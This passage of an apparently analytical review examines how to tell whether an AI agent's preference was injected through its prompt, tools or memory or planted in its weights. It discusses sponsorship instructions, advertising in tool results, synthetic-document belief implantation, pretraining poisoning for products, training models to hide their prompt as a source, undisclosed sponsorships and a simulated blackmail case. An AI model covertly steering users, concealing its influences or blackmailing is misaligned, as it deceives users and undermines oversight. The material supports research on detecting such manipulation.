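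The researchers also tested what an operator could do by adding Wu and colleagues' sentences to GPT-4o's system prompt. Telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests lowered the sponsored rate from 45% to 26%, and telling it to weigh both parties equally lowered the rate to 35%. When told to serve only the website, the rate was 47%. They conclude that a customer can lower the rate more with one short sentence than an operator can by rewriting the system prompt.

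That comparison isn't quite fair to the operator. The customer's best request said how to choose a flight, while the operator's added sentence neither did that nor removed the sponsorship instruction. An operator who wrote "recommend the cheapest acceptable flight" might have done just as well. The two most similar sentences are the operator's appeal to the customer's interests, which left 26%, and the customer's request for an independent adviser, which left 6%. The difference could come from the sentence's position in the conversation or from its wording, and the experiment can't separate the two.

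### Whether these results show that injected preferences are fragile

We can't tell how strongly the drop from 46.9% to 1.0% supports the prediction that injected preferences are weak, because calculating retention requires a control run without the sponsorship instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* reports no such run, and all of Wu and colleagues' main experiments include the instruction. We therefore don't know how often these models would have recommended the more expensive flight anyway, perhaps to a customer whom the prompt describes as a partner at a major consulting firm.

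If the control rate is zero, average retention in the open models was 8% after the request to ignore the instruction, 5% after the cheapest-flight rule, 43% after the change of role and 2% after the comparison table. A modest control rate wouldn't change these figures much. If it were 5% both with and without the change of role, retention for that request would be 36%. For the comparison table, retention would stay below 3% even if the unchallenged control rate were 10%.

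A larger problem is that the rule and the comparison table are criterion instructions, which a model can follow without losing its preference. With both, the model is supposed to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and one of the two flights costs about half as much as the other.

An example with assumed numbers shows how this could produce the low rates. Suppose that without the sponsorship instruction, a model picks the more expensive, sponsored flight in 2% of trials, or −3.9 in log-odds. The instruction raises this to 46.9%, or −0.1, an increase of 3.8 in log-odds. Now suppose that a request for the cheapest flight lowers the log-odds by 4 and doesn't change the effect of the sponsorship instruction. The model then picks the sponsored flight in 1.6% of trials, or −4.1 in log-odds. Retention in choice rates is under 4%, although the sponsorship instruction still adds 3.8 to the log-odds.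 A planted preference that added 3.8 would give the same results.

Two flights at the same price would make a better test, because the rule wouldn't decide between them. A preference still worth 3.8 would lead the model to choose the sponsored flight 98% of the time. If the rate fell to about half, that would show the request had removed the preference. With these prices, a low rate after the rule or the table mainly shows that the models can follow a clear rule about price, which is useful to a customer but gives little evidence of where a preference came from.

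Asking the model to ignore the instruction may better distinguish a preference placed in the prompt from a trained one. A model trained to favour the same airlines would have no such instruction in its prompt to ignore, so the request should weaken its preference less. The request greatly weakened the prompted preference in every model, although gpt-oss-120b and a few others kept some of it. Neither study had a model trained to favour these airlines, so neither could test the effect on a trained preference. Such a model might also take the request as a hint that the customer dislikes favouritism and choose the cheaper flight for that reason.

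To make this request, a tester must also already suspect a sponsorship instruction. Someone who noticed only that an agent kept booking one airline might suspect a stored note or an advertisement in the search results, and "Disregard any system instruction" wouldn't clearly apply to either.

The change of role is closest to a neutrality request, since it asks for independent advice without saying how to choose. It also failed most often. With a control rate of zero, retention ranged from 5% in Qwen3.5-9B to just over 100% in gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, even though each model's preference came from the same kind of sentence in the same place. Treating retention above 50% as a sign of training would have misclassified five of the ten open models. High retention after a neutrality request is therefore weak evidence against an injected preference, at least in models of this size.

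The size of the original effect is also uncertain, because the researchers used a language model to judge which flight each answer recommended, and the result depended on the model. On the same 1,000 answers without a customer request, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, gpt-oss-120b counted 65% and GPT-4o mini counted 71%. The rates after the four requests varied by less than five points between judges. The finding that the requests reduced sponsored recommendations therefore holds whichever judge is used, but the retention figures depend on the judge. If the original rate was 71%, retention after the change of role was at most about 35%, compared with 43% by GPT-4o's count.

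An early version of their software shows how a measurement fault can look like a missing preference. They had limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, and a judge that reasons before answering used them all before reaching a verdict. The software recorded every such case as unclear, and the measured sponsored rate was 4.7%. If a similar fault affected only the challenged trials, perhaps because the challenge made the answers longer, a surviving preference would seem to have collapsed.

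### The agent's role and the questions it asks

The system prompt on the travel website named the sponsors and also made the model the website's own assistant. That role may matter by itself. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) varied the party that a shopping agent acts for, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), and Wadi and Ma's title reports that role assignment induces sponsorship bias. If that holds for the travel website, part of the effect came from the role, and deleting only the sponsors' names would not remove that part. It might also help explain why a change of role was enough for some models. The flight experiments can't confirm this because the role and the sponsorship instruction always appeared together.

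Li's own experiment concerns an agent that asks a question before recommending a product. Each task had two products, one stronger on the first of three attributes and the other on the second, with equal scores on the third. One model asked a simulated shopper which of two attributes mattered more, and the shopper answered honestly. A separate model, which received no information about sponsorship, then used the catalogue and the shopper's answer to choose a product.

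After a neutral question, the second model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). The rate stayed at 40% when Li told the questioning model that the platform would benefit from sales of one product but told it to remain helpful. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Another model, given the same questions and answers, made the same choices every time.

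Li's mild version had no effect, whereas a mild suggestion influenced most of the models Wu and colleagues tested. The wording may explain the difference, since Li's mild version mentioned a commercial interest without asking for anything, while the travel website asked the model to prioritise its sponsors. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks also differed. Li's products are artificial and all follow one template, so the 30-point increase shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

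The model that chose the product had no preference for the sponsor, so asking it to be neutral would have corrected nothing. It based its choices on the shopper's honest but incomplete answer. A tester who challenged only this final step could find that the lean towards the sponsor survived every request, and might wrongly conclude that the preference was in the model's weights. Li's results suggest that persistence tests should examine the whole conversation. A judging model found all 20 sampled recommendations consistent with the shopper's answers, but in all 20 it also marked the earlier question as failing to cover the trade-off between the products.

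### Where the text sits and how long it lasts

Sponsorship can have opposite effects on an agent's choices, depending on where the agent reads about it. On the travel website, a sponsorship instruction in the system prompt made models favour the sponsors. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that shopping agents penalised products tagged "sponsored" and favoured those with a platform's endorsement. The tag is information about the product, which an agent may take as a reason for suspicion, whereas the system prompt instruction is a request from the company that runs the service.

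Text returned by tools adds another difficulty, because the tester's rewording can change that text. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and results, and some of these tools return advertisements. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers, or 0.57% (*Ads for Agents*). Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected were explicitly labelled as sponsored, so the model often has little indication that a result is paid for.

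They also sent related queries to 171 tools that return ads. To compare two sets of results, they divided the number of ads that appeared in both sets by the number of different ads across the two. This measure was 0.94 when they repeated a query exactly. It fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic, and by 0.40 when they kept the topic and changed only the purpose, for instance from a general question to one about buying. Changing the topic made no difference to the ads from 45% of the tools, but it replaced nearly all the ads from 29%.

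Pouryousef and colleagues didn't measure whether the ads affected what agents chose. But if an ad causes a preference, a reworded request may return a different ad or none. The preference will then seem fragile because the ad that caused it is gone, even if the model would have followed that ad under any wording. If a tool shows the same ad for every topic, the preference could carry over to new tasks and seem broad. A tester with access to the tool results can avoid both errors by saving those results and reusing them with the reworded request.

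In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) found that opinions saved in an agent's memory can bias its answers to later requests on the same subject. A trusted configuration file that the agent loads at the start of every task can have a similarly lasting influence, because the same text is present however the user words the request.

A preference stored in the agent's memory or configuration may survive a rewording and a change of task, as a broad preference in the weights would. Replaying saved results from one search wouldn't reveal the stored text, so the tester also has to run the task with a clean memory and configuration.

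## Experiments that put the same content in the prompt and in the weights

The flight experiments tested only prompted preferences. A proper comparison would give the same content to one copy of a model through its prompt and to another through training, then challenge both. Researchers have come closest to this with factual beliefs. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* warns that language models have something like a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, so the result can depend on which behaviour a researcher measures.

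### Training on documents that treat a false claim as true

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all treat a chosen false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach a model that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost $16 to $80 per claim.

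The model learns from these documents as it does in pretraining, without example questions or answers. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a marker that the model read but didn't learn to produce. Without these steps, the trained models tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

Varied documents made the belief broader, much as varied training cases did in the toy model. With the number of documents fixed, training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for tasks that used the claim indirectly. So a planted belief can seem firm when a model is asked about it directly and still be narrow.

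A model can also absorb a claim from documents plainly labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened only the most implausible beliefs, even though the original model recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. A commenter on *Negation Neglect*, which is about models that fail to learn negations, thought such results show that document training works for somewhat surprising reasons and so may work less well in future.

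### The same false claim in a prompt and in training

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, for instance that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Another five misreported events from before the model's training cutoff, including a 2022 abortion vote in Kansas. The last five misreported later events, so nothing in the training data directly contradicted them.

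For the prompted version of each claim, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Injection was therefore more likely to work here than in the flight experiments, which used a single mild suggestion.

Three tests measured *transfer*, meaning whether the model used the claim in new kinds of task:

- In agentic tasks, the model did a job to which the claim was indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven.
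- Questions about implications asked for a consequence without mentioning the claim, for example which safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- Rough estimates required several steps of reasoning. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Both the prompted and the trained models used the false claims widely in these tasks, except for the egregious claims. Both also kept their beliefs when the researchers translated direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the synthetic documents were in English.

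This counts against part of the original hypothesis, that injected content would be less likely than trained content to carry over to a new domain or language. A capable model can apply a fact in its prompt to any task in that conversation. An auditor who saw one of these beliefs in a budget estimate, or in an answer in Korean, would therefore learn very little about whether it came from the prompt or from training.

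The trained and prompted models differed much more when the false claim was challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in the trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. In another test, the models had to find the error in a passage that agreed with the false claim. The trained models usually missed it, except when the claim was among the least plausible. In a third test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns of debate. The trained models mostly stuck to the claim and often tried to persuade Claude of it, while the prompted ones often gave it up.

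In the Kansas example, voters rejected the amendment, but the implanted claim was that they had approved it by 52% to 48%. When the researchers told each model that its earlier answer came from another model with false beliefs, the trained model still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model answered that 59% of voters had rejected it. The prompt had changed the model's answers without removing the correct result it had learned, so the model could still give it.

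This makes *robustness*, or survival under direct contradiction, a more promising sign of a belief's origin than transfer. But the results are hard to turn into retention figures. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so a model that became evasive under pressure would be excluded rather than counted as having lost its belief. For events after the training data ended, the unmodified model already leaned towards many of the false versions, because the real events were surprising and the false version was often just that they hadn't happened. A high belief rate for these claims is therefore partly due to what the model already believed before it was modified.

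Trained beliefs also survived longer reasoning. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six false claims and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of the four ways they prolonged its reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs, and the model changed sides partway through in no more than about 10% of cases. But they didn't run the same test with the claims given in the prompt, so it can't show that surviving longer reasoning is evidence that a belief came from training.

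### When trained beliefs give way

Training didn't make every belief durable. The model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In a harder test, models read full accounts of the true and false versions and had to decide which was right. Neither prompting nor training produced much belief in the egregious claims in this test.

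How well training worked depended largely on how plausible the claim was beforehand, which the researchers measured as the probability the original model gave the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for close to 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Egregious claims also needed more data. In one case, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 but kept the amount of training constant.

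An egregious claim probably fails because it conflicts with so much else in the weights. Training on documents about a cubic law leaves most of a model's knowledge of physics intact, and the model can draw on that knowledge when asked to criticise the claim. A planted preference could also be fragile. An agent trained to favour a hotel with terrible reviews might abandon it when asked to justify the booking, and a tester who relied on robustness would then wrongly suspect that the preference came from the prompt.

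How content enters the weights affects its robustness as much as whether it is there. Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, which directly alters selected weights to replace one association with another. It often implanted one aspect of a claim but not a coherent belief, and the result neither transferred well nor withstood pressure. Training on chats in which a system prompt instructed the model to *pretend* that the claim was true also failed, because the model no longer believed the claim once the researchers removed that prompt.

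Evidence in the context can weaken even a successfully trained belief. Slocum and colleagues ran the model as an agent with a web search tool that returned a detailed account of the truth. This reduced the false belief substantially, and much more than telling the model to scrutinise itself or pointing out contradictions did. But search results supporting the falsehood swayed the unmodified model about as easily. The effect seems to come from a general readiness to accept authoritative text, true or false.

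Accounts presented in the context were most persuasive as search results, less so as statements from users, and least so as system prompts. The main comparison between prompting and training used system prompts, the weakest of these channels, though the prompts were carefully chosen. A belief injected through a web page might be harder to dislodge, but the researchers didn't test how well such beliefs hold up in debate. This gap is important for shopping agents because much of what they read comes from search tools.

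### A model trained to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined the two approaches in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning needs a separate training run for every set of claims. They wanted one model that would believe any claim placed inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt, including claims it had never seen in training.

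They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and several hundred documents for most of the facts they trained on. Each training example was a fact inside the tag, followed by a document that treated the fact as true. They trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. Over many facts, the rule that fits all the examples is to treat the tag's contents as true.

The researchers mixed in true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. Like the balanced cases in the toy model, these examples limit the new behaviour to prompts with a relevant fact in the tag.

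Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts from the same generator as the training facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of training facts raised the rate by roughly the same amount. On 50 facts drawn from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose, from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

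These beliefs held up better than ordinary prompted ones, but not as well as beliefs trained in one at a time. The researchers asked each model whether a claim was accurate, then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. The original model asserted the claim throughout in 0.6% of conversations, while the model trained to believe its tag did so in 47%. Another round of reinforcement learning raised this to 55%. Models trained on the individual fact kept asserting it even more often.

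The 0.6% is the share of conversations in which the model endorsed the claim at the start and after both objections, so it doesn't measure how often an initial belief survived. The original model may have rejected most of the claims immediately, leaving little belief for the objections to remove. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models are better evidence of fragility because they expressed the false beliefs before the researchers challenged them.

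This trained model gets the claim from the prompt, but its readiness to believe the claim comes from the weights. The researchers chose a learning rate at which training didn't increase belief when the tag was absent, so a tester could still find out where the claim came from by clearing the prompt. A tester who could only argue with the model would see it stick to the claim about half the time, and might reasonably guess that the belief came from either the prompt or the weights. Someone could use the same kind of training to make an operator's instructions look like a model's own convictions.

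### Whether the model names its source

A model's explanation of its answer might also indicate where a belief came from. If the belief came from the prompt, the explanation can cite the prompt with a phrase like "according to the provided facts", but a trained belief has no passage there to cite. In Sutradhar and Roger's main tests, the original Qwen3-8B almost always mentioned the prompt when its answer agreed with a false fact.

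In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 facts, varied the number of documents per fact and tested it on 80 others. The last column is a rough calculation, from the other two, of the share of fact-following answers that named the prompt.

| Training | Answers that followed the fact | Followed it without naming the prompt | Share of fact-following answers that named the prompt |
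|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8% | 73% |
| 1 document per fact | 44% | 21% | 52% |
| 10 documents per fact | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 documents per fact | 56% | 28% | 50% |
| 500 documents per fact | 57% | 32% | 44% |

When the original model has the fact in its prompt, it leaves out the source in 27% of the answers that follow the fact. If a model with a planted belief never names the prompt, it is nearly four times as likely to give an answer without a source. After training with 500 documents per fact, the ratio falls below two. Several answers from the same model would add less evidence than these figures suggest, because a model that omits the source once will probably do so again.

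Training on documents had the side effect of making models mention the tag or prompt as their source less often. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reduce these mentions directly. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt, and 0 otherwise. A language model checked both the answer and the reasoning written before it. The mentions then became less frequent on other kinds of task too, though on agentic tasks they remained more frequent than in models trained on a single fact.

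An earlier version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. With that version, the model acted on 95% of the facts but named the source in 78% to 93% of those cases, which shows that a model can believe a fact and still name its source. The researchers also warn that their final reward could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the facts any more deeply. A model that doesn't mention its prompt may therefore only have been trained not to mention it.

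The model's explanation of where a belief came from can also be wrong. One prompt contained the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. In its reasoning, the trained model wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", though it had just read this in the prompt, and then calculated the company's age. A tester who believed the model's account would wrongly conclude that the belief came from the weights.

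How often a model names its source also depends on the model and on how the text is presented. Qwen3.6-27B went along with about 90% of facts after the document training, but at most 20% of its answers went along with a fact without naming the prompt. Qwen3-8B named the source more often when the fact appeared as a news article or policy document than as a single sentence. It also named the source more often for events after its training data ended, perhaps because it had no knowledge of its own to cite instead.

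Models seem to disclose commercial instructions much less often. If a model with a planted preference never mentioned a sponsor, GPT-5.1's 89% non-disclosure rate on the travel website would mean that silence is only about 1.1 times as likely with a planted preference as with an injected one. This ratio isn't directly comparable with those for Qwen3-8B, because Sutradhar and Roger also counted mentions in the model's reasoning, which customers often can't read. An agent's statement that its instructions favour an airline is still useful evidence of injection, but a tester learns little from its silence.

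Planted content can also show up where it is barely relevant. Before Slocum and colleagues added the web pages and marker, their trained models often mentioned the implanted topic when answering only distantly related questions. The models also often stated the claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, because the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" unusually often. The additions greatly reduced the unprompted mentions but didn't eliminate them. An agent that keeps mentioning one hotel chain in unrelated conversations might have a planted preference, although a promotional system prompt could have the same effect.

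### From beliefs to preferences

When someone contradicts a prompted false belief about Kansas, the model can fall back on the correct result. An agent prompted to favour one of two equally good hotels has no correct choice to recall, so its preference might survive arguments that would defeat a prompted falsehood. Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated factual claims, and they list beliefs about values among the things their results don't cover.

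Experiments on personality come closer to preferences. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic. They produced each persona by system prompt, by fine-tuning, and by *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They then instructed the models to drop the persona, for example by ignoring role-play and answering in line with their "real identity", and trained a classifier to recognise which persona remained.

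Personas set by system prompts often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Fine-tuned personas lasted best on average, while steered ones lasted well in two of the three models but poorly in the third. The instruction directs the model back to its default behavior, which means dropping a prompted persona, but after fine-tuning the persona may itself be the default. A shopping agent could similarly be asked to choose as it would without any instructions. This could help separate injected preferences from planted and incidental ones, which are both part of the default.

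The training method also mattered here. Maiya and colleagues had an untrained model write the first answer in a conversation, then asked the fine-tuned model to continue. With preference optimization alone, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84 at recognising the right persona, where 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.86 and 0.95 when the models also trained on their own written reflections and conversations about their character. A preference trained through preference optimization alone might fade after a single neutral answer.

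Transfer may be less reliable for opinions than for facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, though the shift still affected a task that measured gender bias. If product preferences behave like this, a planted preference could weaken in a new domain, while an injected instruction that covers all purchases would still apply.

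Teaching a model beliefs may also be a way to plant preferences. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*) found that training on documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack could make it reward hack more or less often, even though the documents contained no demonstrations. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' documents about Claude's constitution also changed how it acted. By analogy, an attacker might publish thousands of pages that treat one hotel chain as the safest, or that describe AI assistants as usually recommending it.

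A preference that rests on a belief would respond differently to the challenges. Suppose an agent believes that one chain has the best fire safety record. Asking it to be impartial gives it no reason to change its choice, since an impartial adviser with the same belief would recommend the same chain. Asking for the safest hotel would strengthen the preference. Both would be true whether the belief came from training or from a line in the hotel's listing, so high retention after a neutrality request wouldn't show which one it came from. To find out, a tester would have to dispute the safety record itself. Slocum and colleagues found the largest difference between prompting and training when they disputed the belief in this way.

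But many injected preferences are instructions, which can influence a model differently from statements of fact. Sutradhar and Roger tested both in a simulated office where Qwen3.6-27B, which they had trained to believe its tag, could blackmail an executive. It did so in 11 of 60 trials with no stated goal, and in 23 of 60 when a system prompt made business results its primary goal, ahead of ethical concerns. When the tag instead stated the same goal as a fact about the agent, it did so in 14 of 60, and the difference from the trials with no stated goal could easily be chance. The samples are small, and three other goals didn't increase blackmail in either form. Still, the result suggests that a model can accept a statement about its own goal without acting on it as it would on an instruction, so the fragility of prompted facts may be a poor guide to how long an instruction to favour a sponsor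 would last.

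## Experiments that train a preference in and test it on new cases

Several research groups have trained preferences for products or shops into a model's weights and then tested them on cases left out of the training data. Such a test shows more when the new cases differ more from the training cases. A model trained to say that HP printers are more reliable than Epson's will probably also say that they use less ink. Recommending HP's laptops, favoring HP when answering in Chinese, or still favoring HP after a request to be impartial would be a much larger step from its training.

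### Product preferences from pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted preferences during pretraining, the first stage of training. They trained five models from scratch, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text. For 50 pairs of rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, they picked a favourite at random and had GPT-4o write 50 questions comparing the two. They put 40 questions per pair into the pretraining data, with answers that always backed the favourite, and kept the other ten for testing. Planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

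The models then went through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with nothing planted in the data. For each held-out question, the researchers compared the probabilities of two answers, one backing the favourite and one backing its rival. After both stages, the models trained on planted text still backed the favourites more consistently than clean models of the same size. The researchers chose each favourite at random, so any leanings the models had picked up from the rest of the web should roughly cancel out over 50 pairs.

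Planted behaviors don't always survive later training. Zhang and colleagues also planted a phrase meant to switch off the models' safety training, but after the later stages it no longer produced measurably more unsafe answers. They looked for the smallest amount of planted data that has a lasting effect, but only for an attack that makes a model write gibberish, not for product preferences. The gibberish attack still worked when planted in 0.001% of the data.

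Like the training questions, the held-out questions were in English and compared the same two products. They differed mainly in the quality being compared, such as reliability or roadside assistance. The results therefore show that the preference was more than a memorised answer to one question, but not that it would affect a different kind of decision. The researchers also didn't ask the models to be neutral.

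Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested lower doses in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026). They used three of the same pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions with favourable answers for each. They used 40 in pretraining and 20 in the test. The models were smaller, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each learned only one preference. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data.

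Before fine-tuning, even the smallest amount of planted text had a clear effect. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without planted text backed the favoured company 52.5% of the time. With one planted token in every 100,000, the rate was 63.7%. Ten times as much planted text raised it to 71.2%, and a hundred times as much raised it only to 71.5%.

Most of this effect disappeared after fine-tuning, especially in the larger models. The table gives the results for the highest dose, 0.1%. The last column shows the gap between planted and clean models after fine-tuning, divided by the gap before fine-tuning.

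| Parameters | Before fine-tuning: clean | Before: planted | After fine-tuning: clean | After: planted | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% | 40% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% | 28% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% | 25% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 14% |

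Each rate comes from 60 held-out questions, so the gaps of one to three points in the two largest models could be noise. The trend is still evidence against the idea that everything in the weights is hard to change, because a preference that no prompt could have caused lost most of its strength through fine-tuning that wasn't aimed at it.

Graf and colleagues also varied the format of the planted text. One version labelled the speakers as user and assistant, another marked the question and answer with single letters, and a third had no labels. Before fine-tuning, the format hardly mattered, and the effect was 17 to 21 points in every case. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled version left the largest effect in the smallest model (9.0 points) and none in the largest model (−0.3 points).

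This part of the experiment comes close to a rewording challenge, but the test format changed along with the training. The researchers tested each model in the format of its own planted text before fine-tuning and in a standard chat format afterward, so the drop between the two tests combines the effects of more training and a new format. They could have separated these effects by also testing the original models in an unfamiliar format. Some of the apparent forgetting may reflect a preference that was tied to the layout of the text from the start.

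It's also unclear why the earlier study's preferences lasted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while the later study's nearly vanished at 1.3 billion. The earlier models learned many preferences at once, and the two groups used different fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size for product preferences, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

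### A preference below an even split

Pretraining can also affect which tools an agent uses. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with the name and description of one language-identification tool. They tested the model on requests that any of five such tools could handle. It chose the tool featured in the training text 0.6% of the time before the extra training, 12.2% a third of the way through, and 12.8% at the end.

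The planted text made the model choose the tool more than twenty times as often, but still less than the 20% of the time that an even split would give. Without the original model for comparison, an auditor would see an agent that seems to avoid the tool and would have no reason to suspect that anyone had promoted it. An even split can therefore be a very poor substitute for a control without the planted text.

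Blankenstein and colleagues also tested only within the tool's own category. They didn't check whether the agent became more likely to pick other tools from the same provider, which would be the equivalent of testing a new domain.

### How rewarding quality can create a preference for a shop

In the two studies of rival products, the planted text stated the preference outright. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) produced a preference without rewarding a model for choosing a particular shop. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Tulu families, to choose between two products for a shopper. The better product always met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements, such as a colour or a price limit, and the training marked it as the right choice.

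The researchers replaced the real sellers' names with those of invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis. One shop in each pair was the target. In the balanced version of the training data, the target's name was on the better product in 50% of 5,000 pairs. In the other two versions, it was on the better product in 80% and 20% of pairs. The requests, product descriptions and right answers were the same in all three versions, and every pair appeared in both orders so that position didn't indicate the right answer.

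The test used 1,000 pairs of products from requests the models hadn't seen. Both products in a pair met the same requirements, and the shop's name now carried no information about quality. The table shows how often the models chose the target shop. Each range covers the three models, and each model's figure is an average over three pairs of invented shops.

| Target's share of better products in training | Target chosen when products are equally good |
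|---|---|
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |

Product descriptions are often vague, and a model sometimes misjudges which product meets the requirements better. When 80% of the better products come from Kelto, favouring Kelto corrects more of these mistakes than it causes, so training strengthens that preference. A model that always judged correctly would gain nothing from the shop's name.

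The lean is simplest to calculate when the description gives no clue about which answer is right. Let p be the probability that the model picks Kelto. In supervised training, the 80% of pairs where Kelto is right raise the lean in proportion to 0.8(1 − p), and the other 20% lower it in proportion to 0.2p. The two effects balance at p = 0.8, a lean of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 in log-odds. With balanced data, they cancel at p = 0.5 and no lean develops. DPO puts the lean on a different scale, but the two groups of pairs oppose each other in the same way.

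The trained preference changed a large share of decisions. Each product appeared under both shop names in the test, so the target shop would win half the time if the name never mattered and every time if the name always decided the choice. Its win rate of 70 to 75% means that, on balance, the choice followed the shop's name in about 40 to 50% of cases. In the rest, the products or their order mattered more.

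Every answer in the training data was correct, so checking the answers for errors would not reveal the preference. An attacker could produce such a preference by choosing which correct comparisons to include, and a developer could produce it by accident if one shop's listings really do match requests better. Song and colleagues found that existing models tend to favour sources whose items meet more requirements, though this doesn't show how those models were trained. By the definitions used here, the attacker's preference is planted and the developer's is incidental, but both could come from the same data and result in the same weights, in which case no behavioural test could tell them apart.

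Other evidence suggests that preference training can indirectly affect which brands a model recommends. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) attributes changes in open models' brand recommendations to DPO, even though the DPO data contain almost no brand comparisons.

The shop experiment tested the model on new requests, but the layout and kind of task were the same as in training. The prompt also told the model to choose the result that better satisfied the shopper's instruction. The preference appeared despite this criterion instruction because the products were tied on the criterion. The same sentence was present throughout training, so it didn't challenge the preference. Song and colleagues tried other instructions only on existing models, so nobody knows how a request for impartiality would affect the trained preference for Kelto.

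### Removing a preference for Amazon

Song and colleagues then repeated the training with real shop names. Before training, all three models favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress when the products were equally good, choosing it in 53.7 to 62.7% of cases. After balanced training, they chose it in 49.7 to 51.9%. When 80% of the better products in training were from Amazon, the figure rose to 78.0 to 82.5%, and when 20% were, it fell to 17.7 to 25.3%.

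Training on 5,000 comparisons in which the shop's name was unrelated to quality was enough to remove the existing lean towards Amazon. In the earlier toy calculation, training on tasks with an obvious winner barely corrected a preference. The results probably differ because the winners here weren't obvious. When two products differ in one requirement, the agent can choose wrongly, and training can correct the lean each time it causes a mistake. The lean was also fairly weak to begin with.

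Training changed the choice rates more for Amazon than for the invented shops. An existing preference for Amazon could explain why the models chose it more often than Kelto after favourable training, but not why they chose it less often than Kelto after unfavourable training. A familiar name may be easier for a model to use as a cue, although the experiment doesn't test this.

Training on balanced examples may also have removed the preference only in the setting where it was tested. Song and colleagues measured the removal with the layout used in training, where each product had a line naming its source. They didn't put the retrained models back into a full web search, or ask them to choose between Amazon and a rival for something other than shopping.

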